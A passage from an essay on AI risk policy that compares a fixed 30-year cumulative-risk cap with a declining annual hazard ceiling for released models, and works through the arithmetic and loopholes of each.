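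### A fixed horizon or an admitted floor

A constant hazard will eventually exceed any fixed limit on total risk over all time, so a regulator could instead promise to keep cumulative risk below 2% over the next 30 years. The background hazard would fit within this limit, and nobody would have to predict what happens a century from now.

The promise would not count hazards after the deadline. A release in year 29 that adds a constant 0.01% a year would count as only 0.02%, although its hazard adds up to 1% over a century. Counting each release's hazard for 30 years after publication would raise this to 0.3%. Governments could also keep renewing the allowance. Four 30-year periods at 2% each would permit risks that add up to 8%, or about a 7.7% chance of catastrophe.

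Alternatively, a regulator could halve the ceiling every year until it reaches, say, 0.06%, and then hold it there. Old models would account for 0.05%, leaving 0.01% for frontier developers. Over a century, the permitted risk would add up to about 7.6% instead of 2%.

That limit would be more honest than one nobody can meet, but governments might come to treat 0.06% as acceptable and stop trying to lower it. If the law required them to reduce that figure by 3% a year from then on, the permitted risk over all time would total just under 4%. They could meet that requirement only if defenders reduced the hazard from old models almost as fast.
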